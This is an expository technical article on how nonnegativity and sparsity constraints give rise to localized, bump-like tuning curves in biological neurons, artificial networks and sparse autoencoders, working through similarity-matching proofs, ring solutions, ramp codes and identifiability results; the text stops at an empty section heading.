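# Nonnegativity and sparsity as causes of localized tuning in neural networks and sparse autoencoders

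## What localized tuning is, and what the two constraints are

A tuning curve plots one unit's activity against the value of a variable. The unit can be a neuron in a brain or a single element of an artificial neural network, and the variable can be anything that changes continuously, such as position, angle or year. For neurons, the standard tuning curve plots average firing rate against a parameter of the stimulus, as in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006). Tuning is localized when the curve is high over one connected range of values and zero or close to zero everywhere else. Localized tuning is also commonly called bump tuning because the curve looks like a bump.

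The textbook cases of localized tuning come from the rodent brain. Place cells, which researchers found in the 1970s by recording from the hippocampus of freely moving animals, are silent most of the time. Each one fires when the animal's head enters a particular region, called the cell's place field, and different cells have fields in different places. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* (Barry and Burgess, 2014) explains that the few cells active at any moment are enough to identify the animal's current location. This is a population code, meaning that the cells represent the position jointly.

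Grid cells, most numerous in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, also respond to position, but each has many fields, arranged in a regular triangular lattice across the floor (also called hexagonal). The lattices of neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. A unit in an artificial network has place-like tuning if it has a single field and grid-like tuning if it has several at regular intervals.

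The simplest examples of localized tuning involve angles. A head direction cell fires over a range of about 100° around its preferred heading. Crickets sense wind direction with four neurons whose tuning curves, Butts and Goldman note, are truncated cosines with peaks 90° apart. Artificial networks can develop similar tuning. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) describes a network with 100 output units, trained on 71 photographs of a shoe that turned by 5° between shots. After training, individual units responded near particular angles of the shoe, and together they covered the full turn. This arrangement, in which many units each cover their own part of a variable's range, is called tiling.

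*How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations* (Salinas, 2006) describes two general types of tuning curve in sensory neurons, those with one peak and those that only rise or only fall. An explanation of single-peaked tuning therefore has to show why the curves have a peak rather than only rising or only falling.

Bumps in a trained network's tuning curves can have several causes. The network's activities may have been unable to go below zero, or the training procedure may have penalized activity so that few units stayed on. The data may have made bumps likely, or the training target may already have contained them, as it does when a network has to predict the firing of place cells. The cause is harder to identify in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on another model's activations to break them into interpretable parts. An SAE imposes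 both nonnegativity and sparsity itself, so a bump in one of its units could come from the model or from the SAE.

### Activity that cannot go below zero, and pressure to keep few units active

A nonnegativity constraint requires some quantity to be zero or positive. In artificial networks it usually comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, z), which acts on each unit separately, replacing negative values with zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. The biological motive is that a neuron's firing rate cannot be negative. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives this reason for adding the constraint to a family of linear networks, and reports that the learned features then look very different from those of principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most.

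Some researchers require the weights, rather than the activities, to be nonnegative. *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA* (2015) applies this constraint to the connections from simulated place cells to simulated grid cells, because most real synapses along that path are excitatory. Constraining the weights differs from constraining the activities because a unit with only nonnegative weights can never subtract one input from another, while a ReLU unit with signed weights can, as long as the result stays above zero.

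Sparsity pressure is anything that keeps few units active at once. The soft version is an L1 penalty, which adds λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …) to the training loss, where z₁, z₂, … are the units' activities and λ is the penalty's weight. It pulls an activity toward zero equally strongly however small the activity gets, so many activities end up at exactly zero. An L2 penalty, which uses the sum of squares, pulls less as an activity shrinks and tends to leave many small values. The hard version is an L0 limit, which caps the number of nonzero units at k for each input. A TopK rule enforces this limit by keeping the k largest activities for each input and setting the rest to zero.

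A pattern of activity can satisfy either constraint without satisfying the other. A thousand units all at 0.5 form a nonnegative pattern that isn't sparse, while a pattern with one unit at −3 and the rest at zero is very sparse but includes a negative value. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) treats nonnegativity and sparsity as separate ways to factor a data matrix into meaningful parts. Semi-nonnegative factorization forbids negative entries in one factor, while sparse coding puts an L1 penalty on it.

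Nonnegativity and sparsity often occur together in practice, partly because a ReLU outputs exactly zero for any negative input. Another reason is that two nonnegative patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, whereas signed patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be perpendicular with every unit active. So a nonnegative network that has to keep the patterns for unlike inputs perpendicular will use separate sets of active units for them, even if its training includes no sparsity penalty. Sparsity in a ReLU network is therefore poor evidence of a separate pressure toward sparsity.

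### Rotational symmetry

Why should a constraint be necessary at all? Take two units that can go negative, with activities cos θ and sin θ for some angle θ. As θ goes round, the pair traces a circle, one of the examples Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) use in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*. The circle is a manifold in the loose sense common in this field, a curved, low-dimensional set of activity patterns that the population runs through as a variable changes. Now rotate the pair by a fixed angle φ:

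a′ = cos φ · cos θ − sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ + φ)

b′ = sin φ · cos θ + cos φ · sin θ = sin(θ + φ)

The rotation shifts both tuning curves. With φ = 30°, the unit that peaked at 0° now peaks at 330°. But the similarity between the patterns for two angles θ₁ and θ₂, measured by their dot product, is cos(θ₁ − θ₂) both before and after the rotation. Any linear readout of the old pair also works on the new pair if its weights are rotated the same way. Neither the information in the pair nor the similarities between patterns give any reason to say that the unit prefers 0° rather than 330°.

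With two units, a rotation only shifts the tuning curves, but with more units it can change their shape. For example, if the curves are many smooth bumps spaced evenly around a ring, a suitable rotation turns them very nearly into sine waves of different frequencies, and the reverse rotation restores the bumps. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a population's tuning curves determine its geometry (the distances between all its activity patterns), but many different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Each unit's curve is a projection of the same patterns onto one axis, and the set of axes can be chosen in many ways. Whether single units show bumps or waves is therefore arbitrary without some further constraint.

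Nonnegativity removes much of this freedom. No rotation of the cosine and sine pair can satisfy it, since a circle centred on zero always has stretches where some activity is negative. Two more units fix the problem. Write [z]₊ for max(0, z) and use

[cos θ]₊, [−cos θ]₊, [sin θ]₊, [−sin θ]₊

which is the cricket's arrangement. Subtracting the second activity from the first gives back cos θ, and the other two give back sin θ, so the information is all there. (The similarities are not quite the same as before. Opposite angles had a dot product of −1 and now have 0.) Each unit is silent over half the circle.

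If a rotation of these four units keeps their activity nonnegative, it can only relabel them. At 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, exactly one unit is active, a different one each time, so the four activity patterns are perpendicular. A rotation keeps them perpendicular, and nonnegative patterns are perpendicular only when they share no active unit. With four patterns and only four units, each pattern must still have exactly one active unit after the rotation.

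That argument works because each unit is at some point the only one active. Dorrell and colleagues prove a more general result, in which nonnegativity fixes the tuning curves up to a reshuffling of units, provided the curves are "different enough" from one another. When they moved two place-like bumps so that they overlapped too much, they found a rotation that gave different nonnegative curves with the same similarities. The theorem takes the set of curves as given, so it doesn't establish whether they are bumps.

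An L1 penalty can also break the symmetry, even without nonnegativity. The pattern (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45° gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which has an L1 norm of 1.41, so the penalty is lower for patterns that lie along the axes. An L2 penalty on activity is the same for both patterns, because the squares sum to 1 in each. However, the L1 penalty does not break the symmetry for the cosine and sine pair. Rotating that pair only shifts θ, so if all angles are equally common, the average L1 norm is 4/π, about 1.27, whatever the rotation.

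### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector x from the model under study, computes a code z and rebuilds x from the code. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the training problem as

minimize ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z) over W and D, with z = ReLU(xW)

The loss is averaged over many activations. The encoder matrix W maps each activation x to a list of hidden units, usually many more than x has entries. Row i of the decoder matrix D is the direction that hidden unit i adds to the reconstruction, in proportion to its activity zᵢ. An SAE feature is a hidden unit together with its direction. Every row of D must have length 1, since otherwise training could reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking the code z and lengthening the directions to compensate. R(z) is the sparsity term. The standard L1, TopK and JumpReLU designs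 differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The standard design penalizes the L1 sum, TopK sets a hard limit of k active features, and JumpReLU sets to zero any activity below a threshold learned for each feature.

In the formula, the ReLU makes the code nonnegative and R(z) pushes it toward sparsity. Only the code has to be nonnegative. The entries of W and D can have either sign, so an SAE can reconstruct negative activations, though it needs separate features for a direction and its opposite.

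If we rotate every activation, replacing x by xR, an SAE with RᵀW in place of W and DR in place of D computes exactly the same code with exactly the same error. Because of this rotational symmetry, the objective depends only on the geometry of the activations, not on the tuning of the model's individual units. If the SAE's features have bumps, they can't be copies of bumps in single units of the model, and must come from the geometry and the SAE's own constraints together.

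The circle shows how much the constraints can contribute. Let x be the signed pair (cos θ, sin θ), which contains no bumps. Four features pointing right, left, up and down rebuild x without error, with at most two active at a time, and their tuning curves are truncated cosines 180° wide. With 36 features at 10° intervals and a TopK limit of one, only the feature nearest in direction to x is active. Each feature is then active over a range of 10°, and the squared error never exceeds 0.8% of the squared length of x. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference in bump width comes from the number of features and the limit k. These solutions were worked out by hand, and training might not find them, but they are reason enough for caution about the localized features that Bhalla and colleagues report in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B.

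### What proofs, experiments and observations can establish

*Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2018) proves that nonnegativity is sufficient for localized tuning in networks whose objective is to preserve the similarities among their inputs, when those inputs lie on a symmetric manifold such as a ring. The proof is idealized in that it leaves the number of units free and describes the optimum. A network trained on photographs or text may be minimizing a different objective or may have stopped short of the minimum.

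Experiments that switch a constraint on and off give stronger evidence of causation. In the 2015 work on nonnegative PCA, the simulated grid cells settled into hexagonal lattices when the weights had to be nonnegative, and similar simulations without the constraint did not. This is good evidence that the constraint mattered in that setup, but nonnegativity may not be enough elsewhere. In *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out that the result depends on place cell inputs with an unusual profile, a difference of two Gaussians, and that many more realistic inputs produce no grids under the same method. Comparisons across papers provide weaker evidence. Dorrell and Whittington's review describes some networks with ReLU units and others with tanh units, whose activities can be negative, but the networks also differ in what they have to predict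 and which penalties apply, so a difference in tuning could have several causes.

Measuring tuning curves in an existing network can establish that bumps are there and how wide they are, but not why, because more than one process produces them. In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) study a feedforward network trained on data with some of the structure of natural images. The network develops localized fields without an explicit sparsity or efficiency criterion. They attribute the fields to the nonlinear dynamics of learning, in which the non-Gaussian statistics of the data play an important part. Someone who saw only the finished network might well have guessed that a sparsity penalty produced them. The problem is worse for SAE features, since nonnegativity and sparsity pressure are present in every measurement. Separating the model's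 contribution from the SAE's requires either a measurement without an SAE or a test on inputs whose structure is known beforehand.

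## Proofs that a nonnegative code of a continuous variable is localized

The proof by Sengupta and colleagues concerns similarity matching, a way of training a network without labels or target outputs. The network receives inputs x₁, …, x_T, for instance photographs of an object at T different angles, and responds to each one with a list of unit activities, y₁, …, y_T. Training has to make the responses resemble one another as much as the inputs do, with the dot product as the measure of resemblance:

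minimize Σ (xₜ · xₛ − yₜ · yₛ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs t and s.

If activities can have either sign and there are fewer units than input dimensions, PCA gives the solution. For inputs on a circle centred on zero, every unit then has a cosine tuning curve, positive over one half of the circle and negative over the other. For photographs of a turning object, if the similarity of two views depends only on the angle between them, the principal components are sine waves of several frequencies. These are global modes, meaning each varies over the variable's whole range. Because the objective is rotationally symmetric, it doesn't favour the waves over their rotations, and it doesn't select bumps.

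### The threshold and the bound on activity

Sengupta and colleagues make two changes. They require every activity to be nonnegative, and they subtract a threshold α from every input similarity:

minimize Σ (xₜ · xₛ − α − yₜ · yₛ)², with all activities ≥ 0

When two inputs have a similarity above α, the best value of yₜ · yₛ is positive, so their responses should overlap. When the similarity is below α, the best value would be negative, but the dot product of two nonnegative responses can't be negative. The closest possible value is zero, which requires the two inputs to activate separate sets of units.

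The squared term contains products of four activities, which makes the problem hard to analyse, so the paper mostly works with a simpler version:

minimize −Σ (xₜ · xₛ − α)(yₜ · yₛ), with all activities ≥ 0 and |yₜ|² ≤ β

Here the loss falls when similar inputs get overlapping responses and rises when dissimilar inputs do. Without the bound β on the squared length of each response, scaling up all the activities would keep lowering the loss. On a ring, the tuning curves of the squared version (with a limit on total activity) have no known formula, but the paper shows that the optimal solution is localized too.

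Although the threshold looks like a technical detail, it is a form of sparsity pressure. Multiplying out the loss gives a term α Σ yₜ · yₛ, which is the same as

α Σₐ (Σₜ yₐₜ)²

where yₐₜ is the activity of unit a for input t. Since activities are nonnegative, the inner sum is the L1 norm of one unit's activity over the whole data set. An SAE's L1 penalty adds up activity across units for each input, whereas this one adds up activity across inputs for each unit and then squares the total. But the effect is similar. If responses have to keep their length, the cheapest way to reduce this term is for each unit to respond strongly to a few inputs and not at all to the rest. So the objective contains both of the constraints at issue, and a proof that its solutions are localized doesn't by itself credit nonnegativity.

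### Convexity and symmetry

The simpler loss is a linear function of the dot products qₜₛ = yₜ · yₛ between activity patterns, so Sengupta and colleagues optimize over the matrix Q of these dot products. Q can be any matrix that some set of nonnegative patterns could produce. Such matrices are called completely positive.

These matrices form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also permitted. If we scale the activities of one code by √p and those of another by √(1 − p), then combine their units into a single code, its dot products are p times those of the first code plus (1 − p) times those of the second. The combined code has all the units of both, so the argument works only if the number of units is not fixed.

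The proof uses convexity to exploit symmetry. If T inputs are evenly spaced around a ring, rotating the ring by one step leaves all the input similarities unchanged, so rotating an optimal code by one step gives another optimal code. The average of all the rotated codes is also allowed, because the set of allowed codes is convex, and it has the same loss, because the loss is linear. In this averaged code, every tuning curve appears at every position around the ring. The same reasoning works for any data set in which some symmetry maps any given point to any other, and the theorem also shows that the curves of at least one optimal solution are all shifted copies of a single curve.

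The solution can still be hard to compute, because optimization over completely positive matrices is NP-hard for arbitrary data (Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta, 2026, *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching*). A common workaround is a semidefinite relaxation, which allows any matrix with nonnegative entries and no negative eigenvalues, even if no nonnegative code could produce it. Tepper, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2017), in *Clustering is Semidefinitely Not That Hard*, studied one such problem, already known as a convex relaxation of K-means clustering. They found that it also recovers manifolds and can separate one manifold from another, and they attribute this mainly to the nonnegativity constraint.

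Symmetry alone doesn't say what the repeated curve looks like. A set of flat lines would satisfy it. The shape comes from a second condition, which every unit in the symmetric solution has to meet:

[Σₛ (xₜ · xₛ − α) yₐₛ]₊ = λ yₐₜ

where [z]₊ again means max(0, z) and λ is a positive number, the same for every input. Now write wₐ for the sum of all inputs weighted by the unit's activity, Σₛ yₐₛ xₛ, and bₐ for α times the unit's total activity. The condition becomes

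yₐₜ = [wₐ · xₜ − bₐ]₊ / λ

This is an ordinary ReLU unit with a bias, the same form as a hidden unit in an SAE whose encoder includes one.

### The ring

For unit vectors on a circle centred on zero, xₜ · xₛ is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Sengupta and colleagues take a known solution from the theory of ring attractors, which are models of how the brain keeps track of heading. Centred on θ = 0, it is

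u(θ) = A[cos θ − cos ψ]₊

The unit is active from −ψ to ψ, so ψ is the half-width of its bump, and A sets the height.

Does this curve meet the condition, and for which α? With very many inputs the sum becomes an integral. Two integrals of cos θ − cos ψ over the active range are enough to evaluate it:

∫ (cos θ − cos ψ) dθ = 2(sin ψ − ψ cos ψ)

∫ cos θ (cos θ − cos ψ) dθ = ψ − sin ψ cos ψ

Call the first S and the second C. The part of the integral that contains sin θ vanishes because the bump is symmetric, so up to a constant factor the left side of the condition is [C cos θ − αS]₊. The right side is proportional to [cos θ − cos ψ]₊. The two match if αS = C cos ψ, which gives

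α = cos ψ (ψ − sin ψ cos ψ) / (2(sin ψ − ψ cos ψ))

with ψ in radians.

| Half-width ψ | Threshold α | Share of the circle on which a unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| 180° | −0.50 | all of it |
| 120° | −0.33 | 2/3 |
| 90° | 0 | 1/2 |
| 60° | 0.45 | 1/3 |
| 30° | 0.84 | 1/6 |

When the threshold α is 0, nonnegativity alone produces a bump that covers half the circle. A narrower bump requires a positive α, and the bump shrinks toward a single point as α approaches 1.

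Sengupta and colleagues say they have shown only that the bump meets a necessary condition, and they check numerically that it is the optimum. The ReLU form rules out most alternatives to the bump. On this ring, w · x is a cosine in θ for any w, so when α is zero or more, any active unit that meets the condition must be a cosine cut off at some level, which excludes waves with several peaks.

If activities can be negative, the threshold does not change the best code for this ring, which is the cosine and sine pair for every α ≥ 0. The pair's activities sum to zero around the circle, so the threshold term vanishes. Nonnegativity creates the bump, and the sparsity pressure from α narrows it.

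The conditions determine the tuning curve but not the number of units. At α = 0, the cricket's four truncated cosines have the same loss as a continuous ring of units with the same tuning. This is one reason the theorem guarantees "at least one" tiled solution rather than a unique one.

The tuning also depends on the circle being centred on zero. If the circle is lifted off the origin, so that the inputs are (cos θ, sin θ, c), every dot product increases by c², which has the same effect as lowering α by c². With α = 0 and c = 0.57, the half-width grows to about 120°. Once c exceeds about 0.71, the best code has every unit constantly on, with no tuning. So even on a symmetric circle, nonnegativity produces localized tuning under this objective only if the inputs have no large component in common, or if a threshold removes its effect.

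The results also hold for two other symmetric manifolds, the sphere and the set of all rotations in three dimensions. On both, a unit is active within an angle ψ of its preferred point or rotation. On the sphere, this region is a hemisphere when α = 0. The bump is again a linear function of the input, with negative values set to zero.

### Simulations

Sengupta and colleagues first tested the theory on inputs around a ring and on the surface of a sphere. They solved each problem with an offline optimizer that used all the data at once and with a simulated neural network that received one input at a time. On the ring, the learned tuning curves were close to truncated cosines and lined up when shifted to a common centre. On the sphere, the units responded to overlapping patches that together covered the surface. They gave the optimizer many more units than usual because with too few it can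 assign each input to just one unit.

The network version shows how a threshold on similarities can become a property of single neurons. Input weights follow a Hebbian rule, strengthening when the input and the unit are active together. Each unit also has an inhibitory bias that settles at α times its average activity, so a unit that responds to too much of the data becomes harder to activate. A variant of the method, run on standard data sets without the symmetry that the theorem requires, produced receptive fields that were less regular but together still covered the data.

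The experiment described earlier, in which units came to tile the rotation angles of a shoe, comes from Pehlevan (2019), *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules Derived from Nonnegative Similarity Matching*. He used the squared objective with units that emit discrete spikes. He scaled each 576-by-768-pixel image to unit length. The threshold in his formula is α², and he set α to 0.8, so a pair of images counted as dissimilar if its dot product was below 0.64. He trained the network for 18,000 steps.

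Pehlevan set the weight of the objective's optional L1 penalty to zero for this experiment. Localization still probably depends heavily on the threshold as well as on nonnegativity, as it does for a ring lifted off the origin. Pixel brightness can't be negative, so no two photographs have a negative dot product unless someone subtracts a mean. Without that subtraction, an objective with a threshold of zero would not push the responses to any two images apart.

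The online algorithm by Sridharan and colleagues removes the effect of the offset. It replaces the threshold with a requirement that every response have the same average dot product, γ, with all the responses in the data set. Adding a fixed vector to all the inputs then changes the loss only by a constant, so the optimal code stays the same. A second parameter, β, limits the average squared length of the responses. Lower values of γ/β give sparser codes.

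The network had 100 units and was tested on four two-dimensional data sets: a ring, a bunny-like outline, a ring with unevenly spaced points, and four clusters on the rim of a circle. β was always 1, and γ was 0.25 for three of the data sets and 0.05 for the other. In all four cases, the units developed localized fields that tiled the data. For an evenly sampled ring, the calculation above gives a half-width of about 55° when γ is 0.25 and about 11° when it is 0.05, so the choice of γ largely determines how local the tuning looks.

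They varied γ more directly on small patches of photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image data set. At γ = 0.01, the sparsest of three settings, the learned features were sharp, localized edge filters. As γ increased, the features became less sharp and more specific to colour. The outputs were nonnegative in every setting, so the difference must come from γ.

These simulations are good evidence that training can find the bumps the theory predicts, including on data without perfect symmetry. But they all kept their outputs nonnegative, so the evidence that the bumps depend on nonnegativity comes from comparing the nonnegative and signed solutions mathematically.

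### Information per spike

Place-like tuning can also be optimal under an objective that doesn't use the similarity of inputs. Deighton, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Stimulus Information for Self-Supervised Stimulus Encoding*, start from a standard measure of how much one spike of a neuron reveals about a stimulus s, such as the animal's location:

I = Σ p(s) (r(s)/r̄) log₂(r(s)/r̄)

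Here p(s) is the probability of stimulus s, r(s) is the neuron's firing rate for it, and r̄ is the neuron's average rate. They prove that the measure is highest when the neuron fires for a single stimulus. With 100 equally common locations, a neuron that fires in only one of them scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per spike, and a neuron that fires equally in ten of them scores about 3.3.

The sum of the single-neuron scores is a poor score for a population because it counts two copies of the same neuron as much as two neurons with different fields. Deighton and colleagues instead define a joint score for each pair of neurons that accounts for the correlation between their firing, put these scores in a matrix, and use its largest eigenvalue as the population score. Suppose two neurons have equal average rates and each scores I alone. If they are identical, their joint score is I and the largest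 eigenvalue is 2I. If their fields don't overlap, their joint score is 2I and the largest eigenvalue is 3I. The population score is therefore highest for localized fields that don't overlap.

Recurrent networks trained to maximize this score developed units like place cells and head direction cells. They also developed more good place cells than networks trained on the single-neuron measure. The training targets did not include place cells, which rules out one alternative explanation for bumps. However, the objective still depends on the stimulus, because computing the score requires a firing rate for each location or direction.

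This result supports sparsity more than nonnegativity. The measure requires nonnegative rates because it takes their logarithm. But it also divides by the average rate, so a neuron scores well by being silent almost everywhere. Unlike similarity matching, the measure does not depend on which locations are close together, so a field of ten scattered locations scores as well as a field of ten adjacent ones. The proof yields one connected field only because the ideal field is a single location. If trained units have wider fields that are connected, something else must keep them connected, probably the smoothness of the network's response to movement.

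### What happens when the assumptions fail

In their review of grid cell theory, Dorrell and Whittington note that the similarity-matching result assumes that there are infinitely many neurons and that the similarity of two inputs falls with the distance between them. The result also depends on the symmetry of the manifold and the linearity of the simpler objective.

Limiting the number of units appears to have little effect on localization as long as the objective is linear. The convexity argument fails because combining two codes requires extra units, but Dorrell and Whittington numerically optimized nonnegative codes with few neurons and still got place cells. They also got place cells with an objective that matches distances rather than dot products, provided the objective applied to distant positions as well as nearby ones.

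The assumption that similarity falls with distance is harder to drop. A plain bar, for example, looks the same after half a turn, so the similarity of two views might be cos 2(θ₁ − θ₂), which returns to its maximum when the angles differ by 180°. In terms of 2θ this is the same ring as before, so the optimal unit has one bump in 2θ and therefore two in θ. The unit is localized on the manifold of inputs but has two evenly spaced fields over θ, the variable an experimenter would plot. More complicated similarities that rise and fall with distance can produce lattices of fields, as in the simulations with difference-of-Gaussians place cells.

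The symmetry assumption excludes most data of interest, including any variable with endpoints. Sengupta and colleagues sketch an argument for smooth manifolds without symmetry. If the bumps are narrow compared with the scale on which the manifold curves, and the data are dense enough, each bump covers a nearly flat patch, so an approximate solution should exist. They leave the full analysis, including the effect of uneven sampling, to later work.

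Simulations suggest that this is right at least for some manifolds with ends. Genkin, Sengupta and Chklovskii (2019), in *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds*, trained a network with the same objective on 2,000 points from two spiral arcs in a plane. The units tiled each arc with overlapping fields, and no unit responded to both arcs. A layer of the same kind with 200 units represented a Swiss roll, a flat sheet curled up in three dimensions, well enough for a linear classifier to tell apart the squares of a chessboard on it. But these examples don't establish that every variable with two ends will produce bumps, and under other objectives nonnegative units can have ramp-shaped tuning.

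### Linear and nonlinear similarity objectives

In the simpler version of similarity matching, the loss is linear in the similarity of the responses. For two inputs that should be told apart, reducing their similarity from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore counts as much as reducing it from 1.0 to 0.9. Dorrell and Whittington regard this as a flaw. Two positions with a similarity of 0.2 are already easy to distinguish, while two with a similarity of 1.0 have identical codes, so an improvement to the second pair ought to be worth more. Their alternative is to minimize the average over all pairs of positions of

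χ · exp(−|g − g′|² / 2σ²)

where g and g′ are the responses at the two positions and χ is a weight that depends on the pair. Once the responses are further apart than about σ, separating them more makes little difference.

An example shows how this can favour several fields per unit. Suppose that a code has to distinguish six positions with only four units, every response has length 1, and all pairs of positions matter equally. In a place code, each position activates one unit, so some positions have to share a unit. The best arrangement gives two of the units two positions each. Two of the 15 pairs of positions then have a similarity of 1, and the other 13 have a similarity of 0.

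The alternative is a combinatorial code, in which each position activates a different pair of units. Four units form six pairs, which is enough to give each of the six positions its own code. However, 12 of the 15 pairs of positions share one active unit, which gives them a similarity of 0.5.

A linear objective adds up the similarities. The total is 2 for the place code and 6 for the combinatorial code, so the place code wins even though it can't distinguish some positions at all. With Dorrell and Whittington's objective and σ² = 0.1, an identical pair costs 1, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 costs about 0.007, and a perpendicular pair costs almost nothing. The place code then costs about 2.0 and the combinatorial code about 0.08. (With σ² = 1 the exponential is nearly linear over this range, and the place code wins again, by 6.8 to 8.4.)

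Each unit in the combinatorial code is active at three positions. If the six positions lie around a ring, the four units can't all have connected fields. If one unit is active at three adjacent positions, the middle position also activates a second unit. The second unit can't be active at either neighbouring position, because two positions would then have the same pair of active units. It is active at two other positions, so its field must have a gap. Both codes are nonnegative and have the same limit on activity, so the multiple fields come entirely from the shortage of units and the shape of the objective.

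The numerical results in Dorrell and Whittington fit this pattern. With few neurons, the linear objective gave place cells and the nonlinear one gave units with several irregularly scattered fields. With more neurons than positions to distinguish, both objectives gave place cells, because a code with one field per unit could cover the space finely enough. Regular lattices appeared only when the code also had to support path integration, the updating of a position estimate from the animal's own movement.

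## Proofs that nonnegativity can give ramps, or leave the tuning undetermined

The similarity-matching proofs produced bumps for inputs on a ring or a sphere. Many variables have two ends instead, like a brightness or a date, and for these the best nonnegative code may contain no bumps at all. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues work out the case of a single number I, which a linear readout has to recover exactly at the lowest possible energy:

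minimize ⟨|z(I)|²⟩ + λ|w|², with w · z(I) + b = I and z(I) ≥ 0

Here z(I) is the list of unit activities for the value I, the angle brackets denote an average over all values of I, and w and b are the readout's weights and offset. Without the penalty on the weights, the activities could shrink toward zero while the weights grew to compensate. Each unit's tuning curve can be any nonnegative function of I, including a bump.

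At the optimum, though, every unit has a ramp. The optimality conditions make each tuning curve a scaled copy of either the positive or the negative part of one function, which consists of two straight lines that meet at a changeover value c. So there are at most two kinds of unit. ON units are silent below c and rise linearly as the variable increases above it, while OFF units are silent above c and rise linearly as the variable decreases below it. Retinal neurons split variables in this way.

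The split saves energy because a single channel has to be very active at one end of the range. With the best scaling of activities and weights, the cost is proportional to

√⟨[I − c]₊²⟩ + √⟨[c − I]₊²⟩

A code has only ON units when c is the lowest value of I. If I is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the single channel requires 0.58 in these units, and a split at 0.5 requires 0.41.

This advantage shrinks if I is often exactly zero. An ON unit with c = 0 spends nothing on those occasions, whereas an OFF unit is at its most active. For a variable that is never negative, Dorrell and colleagues show that a single ON channel is optimal when

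Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩

Suppose I is zero with probability p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Then ⟨I⟩ is (1 − p)/2 and ⟨I²⟩ is (1 − p)/3, so the right side is 3(1 − p)/4, and the code has a single channel once p exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. The OFF channel fades out gradually as p approaches this value. The changeover moves from 0.5 when p = 0 to about 0.35 when p = 0.2, and reaches zero at the threshold. Numerical optimizations by Dorrell and colleagues showed the same gradual change and confirmed their threshold.

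Sparsity here is a property of the variable, not something imposed on the code. It moves the changeover and can remove the OFF channel, but the tuning curves are ramps at every level of sparsity. The OFF channel can disappear only if the variable has a nonzero probability of being exactly zero. An exponentially distributed variable is usually small but has no chance of being exactly zero, so its optimal code keeps an OFF channel for the smallest values.

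The argument for two channels is that they use less energy. *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (2022) reports that all mixtures of ON and OFF neurons carry the same information, but that equal mixtures use the fewest spikes and populations of only one type use the most. Gjorgjieva, Meister and Sompolinsky (2019), in *Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles*, studied the same split with realistic noise, which the problem above leaves out.

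### When nonnegativity fixes the tuning curves

If two codes have the same dot products between activity patterns, one is a rotation of the other (or a reflection, which makes no difference here). Nonnegativity can rule out every rotation except those that relabel the units, as the cricket's four neurons showed, but whether it does depends on how the units' activities combine.

With only two units, we can see this by plotting one unit's activity against the other's, with a dot for each input. All the dots lie in the upper right quarter of the plane. If the units have well-separated place fields, each is active at some positions where the other is silent, so there are dots on both axes. Turning the whole plot in either direction pushes some of these dots below zero. But suppose the fields overlap so much that neither unit is ever more than four times as active as the other. Then every dot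 is at least 14° from both axes, and we can turn the plot by 14° without making any activity negative:

z₁′ = 0.97 z₁ − 0.24 z₂

z₂′ = 0.24 z₁ + 0.97 z₂

The first new tuning curve falls off faster on the side facing the other field, and the second is wider than before. Neither the dot products nor the nonnegativity constraint favors the old curves over the new ones.

For larger populations, Dorrell and colleagues state the condition in terms of the convex hull of the activity patterns. For two units, this is the shape a rubber band would form around the plotted patterns. An ellipse centred on the average activity that just touches both axes has a width and height equal to twice the average activity of each unit, but its tilt can vary. If an ellipse with some tilt fits inside the hull, and the hull touches it only where the ellipse meets the axes, then every rotation that keeps the activities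 nonnegative only reorders the units. With more units, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with one dimension per unit.

The proof is a matter of adding up inequalities. Let m be the vector of average activities and F the matrix that describes the ellipse, whose diagonal entries are the squares of those averages. A rotation gives each new unit the activity o · z, where o is a vector of length 1. If that activity is nonnegative for all the data, it is nonnegative over the hull and so over the ellipse inside it, which requires

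(o · m)² ≥ oᵀFo

The left sides of this inequality, summed over all the new units, equal |m|² because rotations preserve length. The right sides sum to the total of F's diagonal entries, which is also |m|². The inequality must therefore be an equality for every new unit, so each one reaches exactly zero somewhere on the ellipse. By the condition on where the hull may touch the ellipse, only the original units can do that.

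The theorem can rule out rotations of ramps as well as bumps. Suppose I is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and an ON unit has activity [I]₊ while an OFF unit has activity [−I]₊. All the dots then lie on the axes, and their hull is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A circle of radius 0.25 around the average activity, (0.25, 0.25), touches both axes and fits inside the triangle, so no rotation can turn this pair into anything else.

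Dorrell and colleagues prove that their condition is sufficient and conjecture that it may also be necessary. Taken literally, it can't always be necessary. If the only activity patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tuning is determined up to swapping the two units, but the condition fails because the convex hull of the patterns is a line segment, which can't contain an ellipse.

### Grid modules and integer ratios

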